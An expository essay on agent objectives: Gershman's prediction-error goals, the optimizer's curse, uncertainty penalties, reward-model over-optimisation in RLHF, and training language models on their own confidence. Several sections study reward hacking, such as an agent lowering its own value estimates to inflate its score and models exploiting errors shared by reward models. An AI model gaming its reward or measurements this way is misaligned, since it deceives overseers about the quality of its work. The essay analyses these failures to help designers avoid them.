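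Friston answers that selection will leave only the robot with the lowest average free energy in its environment. Clark doubts this settles the matter, because one must first say what job the robots are competing to do and over what period. A wood contains many kinds of animal, and it isn't clear what would make one of them the best. *The Problems with Prediction* lists several worries called the dark room, including this same one about whether the theory, in its most general form, has any substantive empirical content. Clark's doubt seems justified, but it matters less to a designer, since somebody has to write down P^c anyway and the quality of the agent's behaviour depends on what they write.

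### The sum of future errors

The errors so far have concerned what an agent will observe. An agent that estimates long-run value also makes errors about how well things will go. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, of a step is

δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

where r, γ and V̂ are the reward, the discount factor and the value estimate, as before. With γ = 1, moving from a room that the agent values at 0.5 to one that it values at 0.7 has an error of +0.2 if there is no reward on the way. Learning algorithms normally use this number to correct V̂.

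*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes prediction error as the agent's objective. Samuel Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, wants to explain how people invent goals for themselves. He calls an objective "subjective" if it depends on features of the agent. His main example is expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the temporal-difference (TD) errors the agent will encounter. In his set-up, an agent chooses a goal and gets a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere.

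Over T steps starting from s₀, the discounted errors add up to

(discounted rewards) + γ^T·V̂(s_T) − V̂(s₀)

because the estimates for the situations in between cancel, just as the potentials did in reward shaping. The middle term again shrinks to nothing as T grows. The average of the discounted rewards is V(s₀) by definition, so the expected sum is

U(s₀) = V(s₀) − V̂(s₀)

U is the agent's estimation error at the start, the true value minus its guess. An agent that maximises U looks for situations that it underrates.

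The derivation works only if V̂ stays fixed while the agent adds up the errors. Otherwise the terms don't cancel, as with the dead-end street whose estimate fell while the agent was in it. But the agent is also supposed to learn from its errors, which changes V̂. Gershman therefore assumes that V̂ is frozen or changes only slowly, and compares this with target networks, which are copies of the value estimate that many learning programs keep fixed for a while and then update. An agent could keep V̂ fixed during one attempt at a goal and correct it before the next.

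### The same route, a different goal

The sum of the prediction errors is the ordinary reward plus the cancelling bonus, with the agent's own estimate V̂ as the potential Φ. For a given goal, V̂(s₀) is the same whatever route the agent takes, so the route with the highest V also has the highest U. This does not hold when comparing different goals, because each goal has its own rewards and its own V̂, so a different V̂(s₀) is subtracted.

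Suppose the agent correctly estimates the value of goal A at 0.8 but estimates the value of goal B at 0.1, when the true value is 0.3.

| Goal | V | V̂ | V − V̂ | Mixture, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The agent picks B. It will pursue B as efficiently as it can, although A is worth more than twice as much. Once it has learned that B is worth 0.3, both goals score 0 and it has no reason to prefer either. Gershman sees this problem and offers a mixture,

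αV + (1 − α)(V − V̂) = V − (1 − α)V̂

where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5 the agent picks A. It picks B only if α is below about 0.29. With α = 0.1, B starts ahead by 0.21 to 0.08, and the agent keeps choosing it until the estimate for B has risen above roughly 0.24, when it goes back to A. The mixture thus makes the agent explore first and settle down later.

Gershman argues that an agent that values only expected prediction error has no interest in goals that are too easy or too hard, because it can foresee the result. He cites experiments in which people preferred tasks they were getting better at. In another, four- and five-year-olds fetched a pencil from a wall where some pencils hung within reach and others could be reached only by jumping. Most of the children who were told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, while those invited to make a game of it tended to jump. He reads this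 as efficient pursuit of a goal the children chose for themselves. The experiment fits his theory, but it doesn't show that the children chose the goal because they expected to beat their own forecast.

He also claims that his agent, unlike one that maximises value, wouldn't stay at the end of a maze to relive its victory. That can't be right if the goal and V̂ are fixed, because the two agents then have the same best policy. His agent loses interest later, when V̂ has caught up with the value it estimates and the agent chooses again.

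An agent that always chooses the goal with the highest estimate tries the goals it overrates and corrects those estimates, but never discovers that it has underrated others. Gershman's agent can instead leave its overestimates uncorrected. If it estimates a goal at 0.7 and the goal is worth 0.4, the goal scores −0.3, so the agent may never try it and never correct the estimate.

### Expecting a pleasant surprise

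Choosing B requires knowing that B is worth 0.3, but the agent estimates its value at 0.1. If V̂ already reflects everything the agent knows, its best guess at V is V̂, so the expected error is 0 for every goal. An honest reasoner can't expect to be pleasantly surprised on average, for the same reason that he doesn't expect a test to raise his estimate.

So the agent needs a second estimate of value that is better than the first, at least for some goals. V̂ might be an average of past results that updates slowly, and the second estimate one that updates faster. Or V̂ might estimate what the agent achieves now, and the second estimate what it could achieve with practice, so that the gap measures room for improvement. Gershman mentions in a note that the agent may not know the best policy when it selects a goal and will have to use a substitute for it.

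The objective then rewards a gap between two estimates, so a mistake in either can make a goal seem more promising than it is. Suppose a third goal is worth 0.1, V̂ is correct, and the second estimate is 0.9. The goal scores 0.8, higher than any other, until the agent has failed at it often enough to lower the second estimate. In this case, trying the goal at least produces the evidence that corrects the mistake.

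### Can the agent fool itself?

An agent with this objective can't raise its score by wishful thinking, because raising V̂ for a goal lowers the goal's score. Optimism about a place along the route doesn't help either, as long as the estimate doesn't change, because the gain on arrival is cancelled by the loss on leaving. By contrast, the businesswoman in the theory of optimal expectations enjoyed her inflated estimate, and a model that earns reward for its own confidence can gain in a similar way.

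An agent that can influence its own estimate, however, can raise its score by being pessimistic. Suppose it lowers V̂ for goal A from 0.8 to 0.2 before it starts. The true value is still 0.8, so A now scores 0.6 and beats B. The agent has gained 0.6 without doing anything better. With the mixture at α = 0.5, it would gain 0.3. A student who persuades himself that he will fail an exam, so that passing will feel like a triumph, is doing much the same.

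Freezing V̂ during the attempt doesn't prevent this, because the change happens beforehand. Even an agent that can't edit its estimates directly can skip experiences that would raise its expectations, if it has some control over which experiences it learns from. If it can erase what it has learned, it can master a goal, forget it and master it again, earning up to 0.8 each time, like the cyclist who earned a bonus for every lap.

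Whether the agent would tamper with V̂ depends on how far ahead it plans. An agent that considers each goal separately, and treats V̂ as given when it chooses, has no reason to tamper with it even if it could, but an agent that plans over many attempts and adds up their scores does. The designer could remove that reason by counting revisions as errors too, so that lowering V̂ by 0.6 also lowers the agent's score by 0.6. Gershman's definition doesn't count revisions, because his TD errors come only from moves between situations. The designer could instead have a separate procedure set V̂ from a complete record of past attempts, which the agent can't edit.

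Gershman uses the theory to explain why people who overrate their prospects often avoid information. For example, people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate the risk and avoid the genetic test. He suggests that agents put off negative errors for as long as they can and hurry towards positive ones. His formula doesn't imply this. Suppose a man puts his chance of promotion at 0.8 when it is really 0.5, and promotion is worth 1. If he asks his manager today, he has an error of −0.3 now and an average error of 0 when the decision comes. If he waits, the −0.3 comes with the decision, so the total is the same. Discounting makes no difference, because with V̂ fixed the sum is V − V̂ at the start, whenever the news arrives. And if the information could help him get the promotion, it would raise V, so he should ask. The prediction could still hold for someone who looks only a few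 steps ahead, since the bad news might then fall outside the sum.

### Signed and absolute errors

Keeping the sign of the error protects Gershman's agent from the noisy television. Suppose a slot machine costs nothing to play and pays 1 half the time, and the agent correctly values each play at 0.5. Its errors are +0.5 and −0.5 equally often, so they average 0. An agent rewarded for the absolute size of the error would receive 0.5 per play forever. It would also receive 0.4 for each round trip between the rooms valued at 0.5 and 0.7, until learning changed the estimates. Gershman also points out that such an agent will pursue goals that turn out worse than expected.

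Working programs have nevertheless used the absolute error, mainly to guide exploration. Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025), in *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*, train two policies together. One maximises the ordinary reward, and the other maximises the absolute TD errors of the first. During training the agent chooses between the actions the two policies suggest, favouring the one with the larger estimated advantage.

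Griesbach and D'Eramo had to solve three problems to make this stable. First, the two policies may visit such different places that one can't learn from what the other, the explorer, finds, so the researchers mix the two. Second, absolute errors are never negative, so an explorer that adds them up has a reason to avoid finishing the task, because finishing ends the reward. The researchers therefore have it seek the single largest discounted error on its path. Third, the explorer's reward changes every time the other policy learns something, so they give the explorer a summary of the current value estimates, taken at 16 sample points, to let it learn how its reward depends on them. In their experiments, a standard learning program called Soft Actor-Critic with this addition did well with frequent rewards, with rare ones, and with a penalty on every action, without retuning.

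This program uses the agent's prediction errors to choose what to explore during training, but the reward for the policy that does the task never includes them. A persistent source of noise can therefore waste exploration time without becoming part of the finished agent's objective.

Parker and Sheppard's *Biasing Exploration towards Positive Error for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents the closest tested method to Gershman's idea. The method steers exploration towards actions with positive TD errors. They report that it speeds up learning on a range of tasks and can lead to a better policy on some hard ones. It doesn't cover the more original half of Gershman's proposal, which is choosing goals.

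Gershman's paper contains no working algorithm. He says that the idea is not fully worked out for practical use, and leaves open how well it would cover a large space of goals and whether it would stabilise. His laboratory lists the paper as submitted under *Working papers*, and as of October 2026 nobody seems to have published a reply or a direct experimental test.

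## Correcting for unreliable estimates

Gershman's agent looks for goals it underrates. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick options it overrates, even if its estimates are right on average. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and proposed correcting for it by changing the agent's beliefs. Many designers instead subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the objective.

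### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose a company can choose one of three projects, all truly worth 0. It estimates the value of each, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. The company will choose the project with the highest estimate and be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 projects, the average disappointment is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

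The effect is smaller when the projects differ in true value, because the project with the highest estimate is then often the best one. Smith and Winkler simulated this and later corrected their original figures for disappointment, which were too low (Smith and Winkler 2007).

| Gap between the true values | Chance of choosing the best project | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
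| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

If the company knows nothing else about the projects and all the estimates are equally reliable, choosing the project with the highest estimate is still the right decision. The company's mistake is to believe that estimate, which might lead it to pay 0.5 for a project worth nothing.

When some estimates are less reliable than others, choosing the option with the highest estimate can mean choosing a worse option. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten boxes of gold coins. The first is accurately labelled as holding 50 coins. The labels on the other nine range from 36 to 60, and each is wrong by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. All nine hold 45 coins, so anyone who takes the box labelled 60 gets five fewer coins than the first box holds.

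### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with what the agent believed beforehand. If the prior belief and the errors are both normally distributed, the result is

corrected value = m + (x − m) × t² / (t² + s²)

where x is the estimate, s² is the variance of its error, and m and t² are the mean and variance of the prior belief. The correction moves every estimate towards m, and moves unreliable ones further, so statisticians call it shrinkage.

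Suppose projects of a certain kind have an average value of 0 with a variance of 4. The company estimates one project at 10 with an error variance of 4, and another at 7 with an error variance of 1. The first estimate shrinks by half, to 5. The second shrinks by a fifth, to 5.6, so the company should choose the second project.

This works because the company knows the estimates but not the true values. An unbiased estimate is right on average across all the estimates one might make of the same project. But the company needs the average true value of projects that get an estimate of 10, which the formula gives. If the prior is right, choosing the highest corrected value causes no disappointment on average. Smith and Winkler call the approach "disciplined skepticism". It doesn't change the utility function, and new evidence can revise every number used in the correction.

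The weak point of this correction is the prior, and several commenters ask where it should come from. If the company in the first example used a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, it would halve its estimates, and the best of three worthless projects would still look worth 0.42. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) also points out that a prior that is too wide leaves some of the bias. With records of many similar projects, the company can estimate the prior from the data. Mudd and colleagues (2025) do something like this for online experiments, where firms often use the same data to choose a website change and to measure how well it works. Their method adjusts how much it shrinks the estimate for each experiment, which makes the results less sensitive to the choice of prior.

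### Subtracting a penalty

Designers who don't want to specify a prior often subtract k standard deviations from each estimate. The table compares this with shrinkage for the company's two projects.

| Method | First project | Second project | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10 | 7 | First |
| Shrinkage, prior variance 4 | 5 | 5.6 | Second |
| Shrinkage, prior variance 100 | 9.6 | 6.9 | First |
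| Penalty, k = 1 | 8 | 6 | First |
| Penalty, k = 2 | 6 | 5 | First |
| Penalty, k = 4 | 2 | 3 | Second |

The penalty leads to the same choice as the first kind of shrinkage only if k is above 3. No single k gives the corrected values, which require a k of 2.5 for the first project and 1.4 for the second. If the prior variance is 100, a k of 4 leads to the wrong choice and costs the company 2.7 on average. In the box example, any k above about 1.2 is enough to reject the box labelled 60.

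So choosing k requires knowing how much the true values vary and how far each estimate is from the prior mean, as well as the estimates and their standard deviations. A penalty also moves any estimate below the prior mean in the wrong direction. For example, an estimate of −10 with an error variance of 4 should rise to −5, but a penalty lowers it further.

A penalty may still be a reasonable rough substitute when most options are poor and the high estimates are the ones to doubt. But like the penicillin bonus, it puts a guess about the world into the objective.

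### When certainty becomes a goal

An agent that loses points for uncertainty will try to become more certain, whether or not this helps it decide. Suppose the brother thinks penicillin gives his sister a 0.9 chance of survival, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that she has a 0.3 chance without it. He could spend an hour on tests that would determine her chance with penicillin almost exactly, but the delay would lower it by 0.02. No plausible result would make him withhold the drug, so he should give it now.

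If his objective subtracts one standard deviation, giving the drug now scores 0.85 and testing first scores about 0.88. He therefore runs the tests, which lowers his sister's chance of survival by two percentage points for information that changes nothing. Unlike an expected utility maximiser, he values certainty as an end.

The same objective favours whatever is easy to measure. Suppose that, after correcting for unreliable evidence, a health service expects one programme to save 10 lives, with a standard deviation of 3, and another to save 6, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With k = 2, the first programme scores 4 and the second 5.6, so the service chooses the second and saves four fewer lives on average. This counts the unreliability of the evidence twice, once through shrinkage and again through the penalty, just as the family in the penicillin example counted survival twice.

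The utilities of the outcomes already include ordinary caution about money, and that caution gives no reason to pay for precision that won't affect the decision. An agent that can influence its own reported uncertainty might be able to lower it without paying, which is one danger of rewarding a language model for its own certainty.

### Estimates built on maxima

The optimiser's curse gets worse when the value of one choice depends on the estimated value of later choices. In a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman describes a decision tree in which chance first puts you in one of several situations, and you then choose between two options. A natural way to value the tree is to take the higher estimate in each situation and average the results. If all the options are truly worth 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the higher of two estimates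 averages 0.56, so the tree appears to be worth 0.56 too. Averaging over more situations doesn't help, because the higher estimate tends to be too high in each of them. Gelman stresses that the decisions may be fine and that the problem is an overly optimistic estimate of what they will yield.

Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, repeats this step over and over. The agent keeps an estimate Q̂(s, a) of the long-run value of taking action a in situation s. After each step it moves that estimate towards

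r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next situation. The formula takes the highest estimate at face value.

Suppose the agent never receives any reward, so the true value of every action is 0. It has three actions in every situation, and each estimate of an action's value has a fresh error with a standard deviation of 1. One step from the end, the best action looks worth 0.85 on average. Two steps from the end, every action leads to a situation that seems to be worth 0.85, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 the best one looks worth 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.61. Three steps from the end, it looks worth 2.30. Far from the end, the overestimate settles at about 8.5, the only solution of x = 0.85 + 0.9x, which is ten times the overestimate one step from the end.

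An overestimate that is the same everywhere doesn't affect the agent's choices. But the maximum of 30 noisy estimates tends to be higher than the maximum of three, so the agent may prefer a road because it leads to a place with more options, or one it knows less about. In small problems the errors shrink as the agent tries each action many times, but they never disappear entirely when a neural network estimates values for millions of situations.

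In 2010 Hado van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning, which keeps two sets of estimates and trains them on different experiences. One set picks the action and the other provides its value:

r + γ Q̂₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q̂₁(s′, a′)

If an action has the highest estimate in the first set only because of an error, the second set probably doesn't share that error. In the example with no rewards, the second estimate of the chosen action averages 0. But the method can also produce estimates that are too low. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, ordinary Q-learning estimates the higher value at 1.20 on average. Double Q-learning estimates it at 0.76, because the better action has the higher estimate in the first set only 76% of the time. This matches the true average value of the chosen action, but the agent could get 1 by always choosing the better one.

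Whether an error builds up over time depends on the kind of error. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents that can rewrite themselves and receive utility between 0 and 1 at each step. An agent that optimises perfectly, but whose utility function is wrong by up to ε per step, can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs. An agent that has the right utility function, but accepts choices up to ε worse than the best, can lose as much as ε/γ^(t−1) after t steps, up to everything that was attainable. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the first agent never loses more than 0.2 out of a possible 10, but the second could lose all 10 by step 67. Discounting makes a large loss in the distant future look small when the agent rewrites itself. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical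 agent would do so badly.

### Learned reward models

Most of the recent work on this problem concerns language models. Developers often show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the preferences and score new answers. The simplest way to use the reward model is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This is the same kind of choice as Smith and Winkler's choice between projects, sometimes with thousands of options. Developers also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

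As the search continues, scores keep rising, but the real quality of the answers often peaks and then falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Quality falls when some kinds of answer have much larger errors than others and a wide search finds those answers. In the simplest form of the optimiser's curse, where errors are independent, normal and of equal size, choosing from more answers still gives a better one on average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a reward model can predict people's preferences accurately on its test data and still be a bad target, because the optimised model writes answers unlike those in the data.

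Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried combining the scores of five reward models, which they trained on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three rules:

- the average score;
- the lowest score;
- the average minus λ times the variance of the five scores.

A much larger reward model replaced human judges, and in some experiments the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of the preferences. They chose from as many as 12,500 answers per question. All three rules improved the final quality, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Taking the lowest score and penalising variance both prevented over-optimisation in best-of-n, but averaging did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original model.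 With a single reward model, this penalty had to be 20 times as large to prevent over-optimisation, which made the answers worse.

Coste and colleagues used the large reward model's scores as the truth, so their experiment couldn't reveal that model's own mistakes about human preferences. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used preferences from people in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) and were less optimistic. They trained five base models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models, which made 25 for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different base models each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks.

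Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models built from different base models worked better than ensembles built from the same one, and that both worked better than a single reward model. But training still led the language models to exploit errors that all the reward models shared. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for overall quality, and chat assistants overused stock formats. Using the lowest score in the ensemble worked less well than using the average, the median, or the average minus a standard deviation.

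### Errors that the judges share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why adding judges has limited benefits. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their average score has variance

σ² × ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J )

Only the first term shrinks towards zero as J grows. In one test on real models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

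Disagreement between the judges measures only the part of the error that they don't share. Suppose four judges give a good but unusual answer 7, 8, 9 and 10, and all give 8 to a long-winded answer that deserves 5. The good answer has the higher average, 8.5 to 8. But the long-winded one scores higher if we use the lowest score, 8 to 7, or a variance penalty with λ = 0.5, 8 to 7.875. The cautious rules make the result worse because the judges all overrate the long-winded answer by the same amount.

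Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can detect a shared error. If every judge overrates an answer by 3, the scores are the same as if the answer were 3 points better and the judges were right. Detecting the error requires reliable outside evidence. If a researcher treats one stronger judge as the truth, that judge's own errors look like an error shared by all the others. Two such judges from different model families agreed moderately about answers to maths problems, with a correlation of 0.42, but the correlation was −0.21 on open-ended questions.

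In the main comparison, a very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, and six rules each chose one answer using scores from up to five judges. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. Averaging the judges' scores found a correct answer to 10.0% of the problems. Ranking answers by their lowest score, penalising variance and weighting judges by correlations each found 10.8%, but the difference from averaging was too small to separate from chance. The best single judge found 7.5%. On average, a panel of five did 2.8 percentage points better than one judge. The language model solved only 3% of these problems in a single attempt, and a stronger model might give different results.

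### Choosing the size of the penalty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, try to derive the penalty. They imagine an adversary who can make the reward worse than the designer believes, but who pays more the further he departs from those beliefs. The designer should then use the score

−β log E[ e^(−r/β) ]

where r is the uncertain reward and β sets the adversary's price. When β is very large, this is the average. As β approaches 0, it becomes the lowest possible reward. If r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the score is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), so Coste and colleagues' λ should be 1/(2β).

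If eight of ten judges give an answer 8 and the other two give it 0, the average is 6.4. The exact score is 5.8 with β = 10, 1.6 with β = 1, and 0.8 with β = 0.5. At β = 0.5, the formula for normal distributions gives −3.8, which is lower than any judge's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend that formula for small ensembles, because they contain too little information for a more detailed estimate. With five judges, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

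This makes the assumptions behind each rule clear, but it doesn't determine the size of the penalty. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the strength of the ordinary penalty for drifting from the original model, though they acknowledge that the two could differ. They also derive a version without an adversary, in which uncertainty raises the score by σ²/(2β) instead of lowering it, so whether uncertainty counts for or against an answer depends on whether the designer assumes an adversary.

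Others choose the size by experiment. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) turn the curiosity reward into a penalty. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers, and subtract its prediction error from the score of each new answer. A large error suggests that the answer is unlike those the reward model can score reliably. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen answer when a model with 3 billion parameters generated 512 answers to each question.

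| Selection by | School maths | Harder maths | Mixed hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On school maths, the reward model alone had reached 79.3% accuracy with fewer answers, so searching over more answers lowered its accuracy. The penalty prevented most of that decline. In a separate comparison on the same problems, accuracy rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 76.0% with a penalty weight of 0.4 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8.

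But in the other two columns, the best result came from ignoring the reward model. The program was then simply picking the most typical answer, rather than correcting a score for uncertainty. That is sensible when typical answers are right more often than those the reward model scores highly, but it would reject a better answer that was unusual. Some of the benefit may also come from format, since one of the two examples that Yu and colleagues discuss is a wrong answer that didn't follow the required layout. Better prediction also didn't give a better measure of uncertainty. Larger networks roughly halved the prediction error but led to slightly worse choices, apparently because they had learned to predict the unusual answers too.

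### Pessimism about fixed data

The case for a penalty is strongest when the agent can't collect more data. Suppose a hospital has records for a standard drug, which 1,000 patients took and 70% survived, and for 50 rare drugs, each taken by two patients. If the true survival rate for every rare drug is 50%, there will almost certainly be at least one whose two patients both survived. A hospital that chooses the drug with the highest observed rate will then switch from a drug with a 70% survival rate to one with a 50% rate.

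A pessimistic hospital ranks each drug by a lower confidence bound, the estimate minus a margin wide enough to cover the likely error. For the hospital to be 95% sure that all 51 margins are wide enough, a standard formula sets the margin at 0.06 for the common drug and 1.38 for each rare one. The common drug's bound is 0.64. Even a rare drug with a perfect record has a bound below 0, so the hospital keeps the common drug.

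To prove the guarantee, let Q(a) be the true value of option a, Q̂(a) the estimate and b(a) the margin, and suppose that for every option the estimate is within b(a) of Q(a).

1. The agent chooses the option c with the highest lower bound. Its true value Q(c) is at least Q̂(c) − b(c).
2. That bound is at least as high as the bound for any other option a, which is Q̂(a) − b(a).
3. Since Q̂(a) is at most b(a) too low, this is at least Q(a) − 2b(a).
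4. So Q(c) ≥ Q(a) − 2b(a) for every option a.

The agent's loss compared with the best option depends only on how well the data cover that option. The number of badly measured alternatives matters only because it makes the margins slightly wider. If an agent trusts the raw estimates, its loss also depends on the margin of the option it chooses. In 2021, Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang proved a version of this result for tasks with many steps.

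The clearest way to choose k is to make the penalty large enough that all the margins hold at once with the probability the designer wants. For the company's two projects, a probability of 95% requires a k of about 2.24, so the pessimist chooses the first project, although shrinkage with a prior variance of 4 favours the second. Shrinkage does best on average if the prior is right, while pessimism limits the loss without requiring a prior.

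Even with this kind of pessimism, the hospital's only goal is survival, not certainty, and it can't make its estimates more precise because the data are fixed. An agent that can experiment often adds a margin to each estimate instead of subtracting one. Many learning programs do this during exploration, because an uncertain option is worth trying if it might turn out to be the best.

The guarantee assumes that the data include enough cases of a good option. If one of the rare drugs saves 95% of patients, the hospital will still not choose it, which is consistent with the theorem because the drug's margin is so wide. The guarantee also assumes that the margins cover every kind of error. If doctors gave the common drug mainly to healthier patients, its true survival rate could be far below 64%, and more records of the same kind would only make the hospital more confident in the wrong number.

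The second assumption is hard to meet for reward models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the worst reward within a confidence region, but assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. If people care about something those features leave out, the region may not contain the true reward. Yu and colleagues' proof that their method beats plain best-of-n likewise covers only a simplified linear setting. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the worst case over an ensemble whose members learn from preferences without a separate reward model. If every member overrates the same answer, the minimum is still too high.

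Afrin and Shihab derived a bound that covers shared errors, by comparing the judges with two outside measures of quality whose errors must be unrelated. They tried it on school maths, where a program can check the answers. With 80 pairs of answers, the bound was so wide that it ruled nothing out, and they estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs.

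## Training a model on its own confidence

The judges in those experiments were separate from the model they judged, and detecting their shared errors still required reliable outside evidence. Correct answers are expensive to collect, and for some questions nobody has them. In 2025 several research groups therefore removed the outside judge and rewarded language models for confidence in their own answers. The idea is plausible because a capable model tends to be right more often when it is confident. The reward is self-referential, but like a length penalty, it has a definite value for every answer.

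### Three measures of confidence

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, measured confidence by agreement. Their model writes 64 answers to a question, and the most common final answer serves as the label:

reward = 1 if the answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise

In test-time reinforcement learning, the model trains on a test's questions, without the correct answers, and then takes the test.

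Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used the model's probabilities instead. Before writing each token, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal:

reward = average over positions t of [ −(1/K) × sum over tokens j of log( K·p_t(j) ) ]

where K is the size of the vocabulary and p_t(j) is the probability of token j at position t.

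Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, rewarded low entropy, which means probabilities concentrated on few tokens:

reward = sum over positions t of [ sum over tokens j of p_t(j)·log p_t(j) ]

They also tried using the log probability of the whole answer as the reward. The table compares self-certainty and negative entropy at a single position, for a vocabulary of four tokens.

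| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 each | 0 | −1.39 |
| 0.7, and 0.1 for each of the others | 0.43 | −0.94 |
| 0.97, and 0.01 for each of the others | 2.08 | −0.17 |
| Two at almost 0.5, two at one in a million | 5.87 | −0.69 |

In the last row, the model gives two tokens similar probabilities, yet it has the highest self-certainty because it gives the other two almost no probability. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens or more, nearly all unsuitable at any given point, so self-certainty depends heavily on how close to zero the model puts their probabilities. Zhao and colleagues chose self-certainty partly because earlier work had found it less biased towards long answers than entropy.

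### The early gains

All three rewards produced large improvements.

| Reward | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| Majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| Majority vote | Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-3B | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3% | 15.3% |

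The self-certainty model trained only on maths problems. When the same model trained on the correct answers, it reached 63.6% on MATH-500 but only 8.5% on the programming test. Agarwal and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well with the entropy reward as with standard methods that used 60,000 labelled examples. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 33.7% to 51.6% on maths tests when it was rewarded for low entropy over the meanings of its answers.

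The gains were uneven. With the majority-vote reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Agarwal and colleagues saw smaller gains on Llama-3.1-8B, and none on a task about individual people's values, where confidence is a poor guide to quality.

Part of the improvement probably wasn't in reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 32.5% of the second-hardest group, so something other than difficulty was lowering its scores. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens. Training with the majority-vote reward cut this to 624 and raised accuracy to 71.2%. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) notes that the Qwen maths models often fail to follow instructions, so their scores start near zero and the later gains look very large. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025),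 in *No Free Lunch*, likewise attribute most of the early gain to better instruction-following.

Another possible explanation is that the test questions were in the models' original training data. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* addresses this with a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on data without test questions. Its performance still improved substantially after about ten training steps on a single unlabelled example. One example can't teach a model much mathematics, so the training presumably helped the model make better use of abilities it already had.

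### When the majority is right, and when it is wrong

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 40%. In a vote among 64 independent answers, the right answer wins about 95% of the time. The winning answer is therefore a much more reliable label than a single answer, and training the model towards it raises accuracy from 60% towards 100%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula for the probability that the vote is right, which approaches 1 as the number of answers grows, provided that each answer is right more than half the time.

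Now suppose the model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. The wrong answer wins the vote about 95% of the time, so it earns an average reward of about 0.95, and the right answer earns about 0.05. Training makes the wrong answer more common, so it wins even more often, until the model gives it every time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general result that the probability of the most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not it is correct. As with the self-confirming rule for gambles, the objective has more than one solution, and here the starting point determines which one the model reaches.

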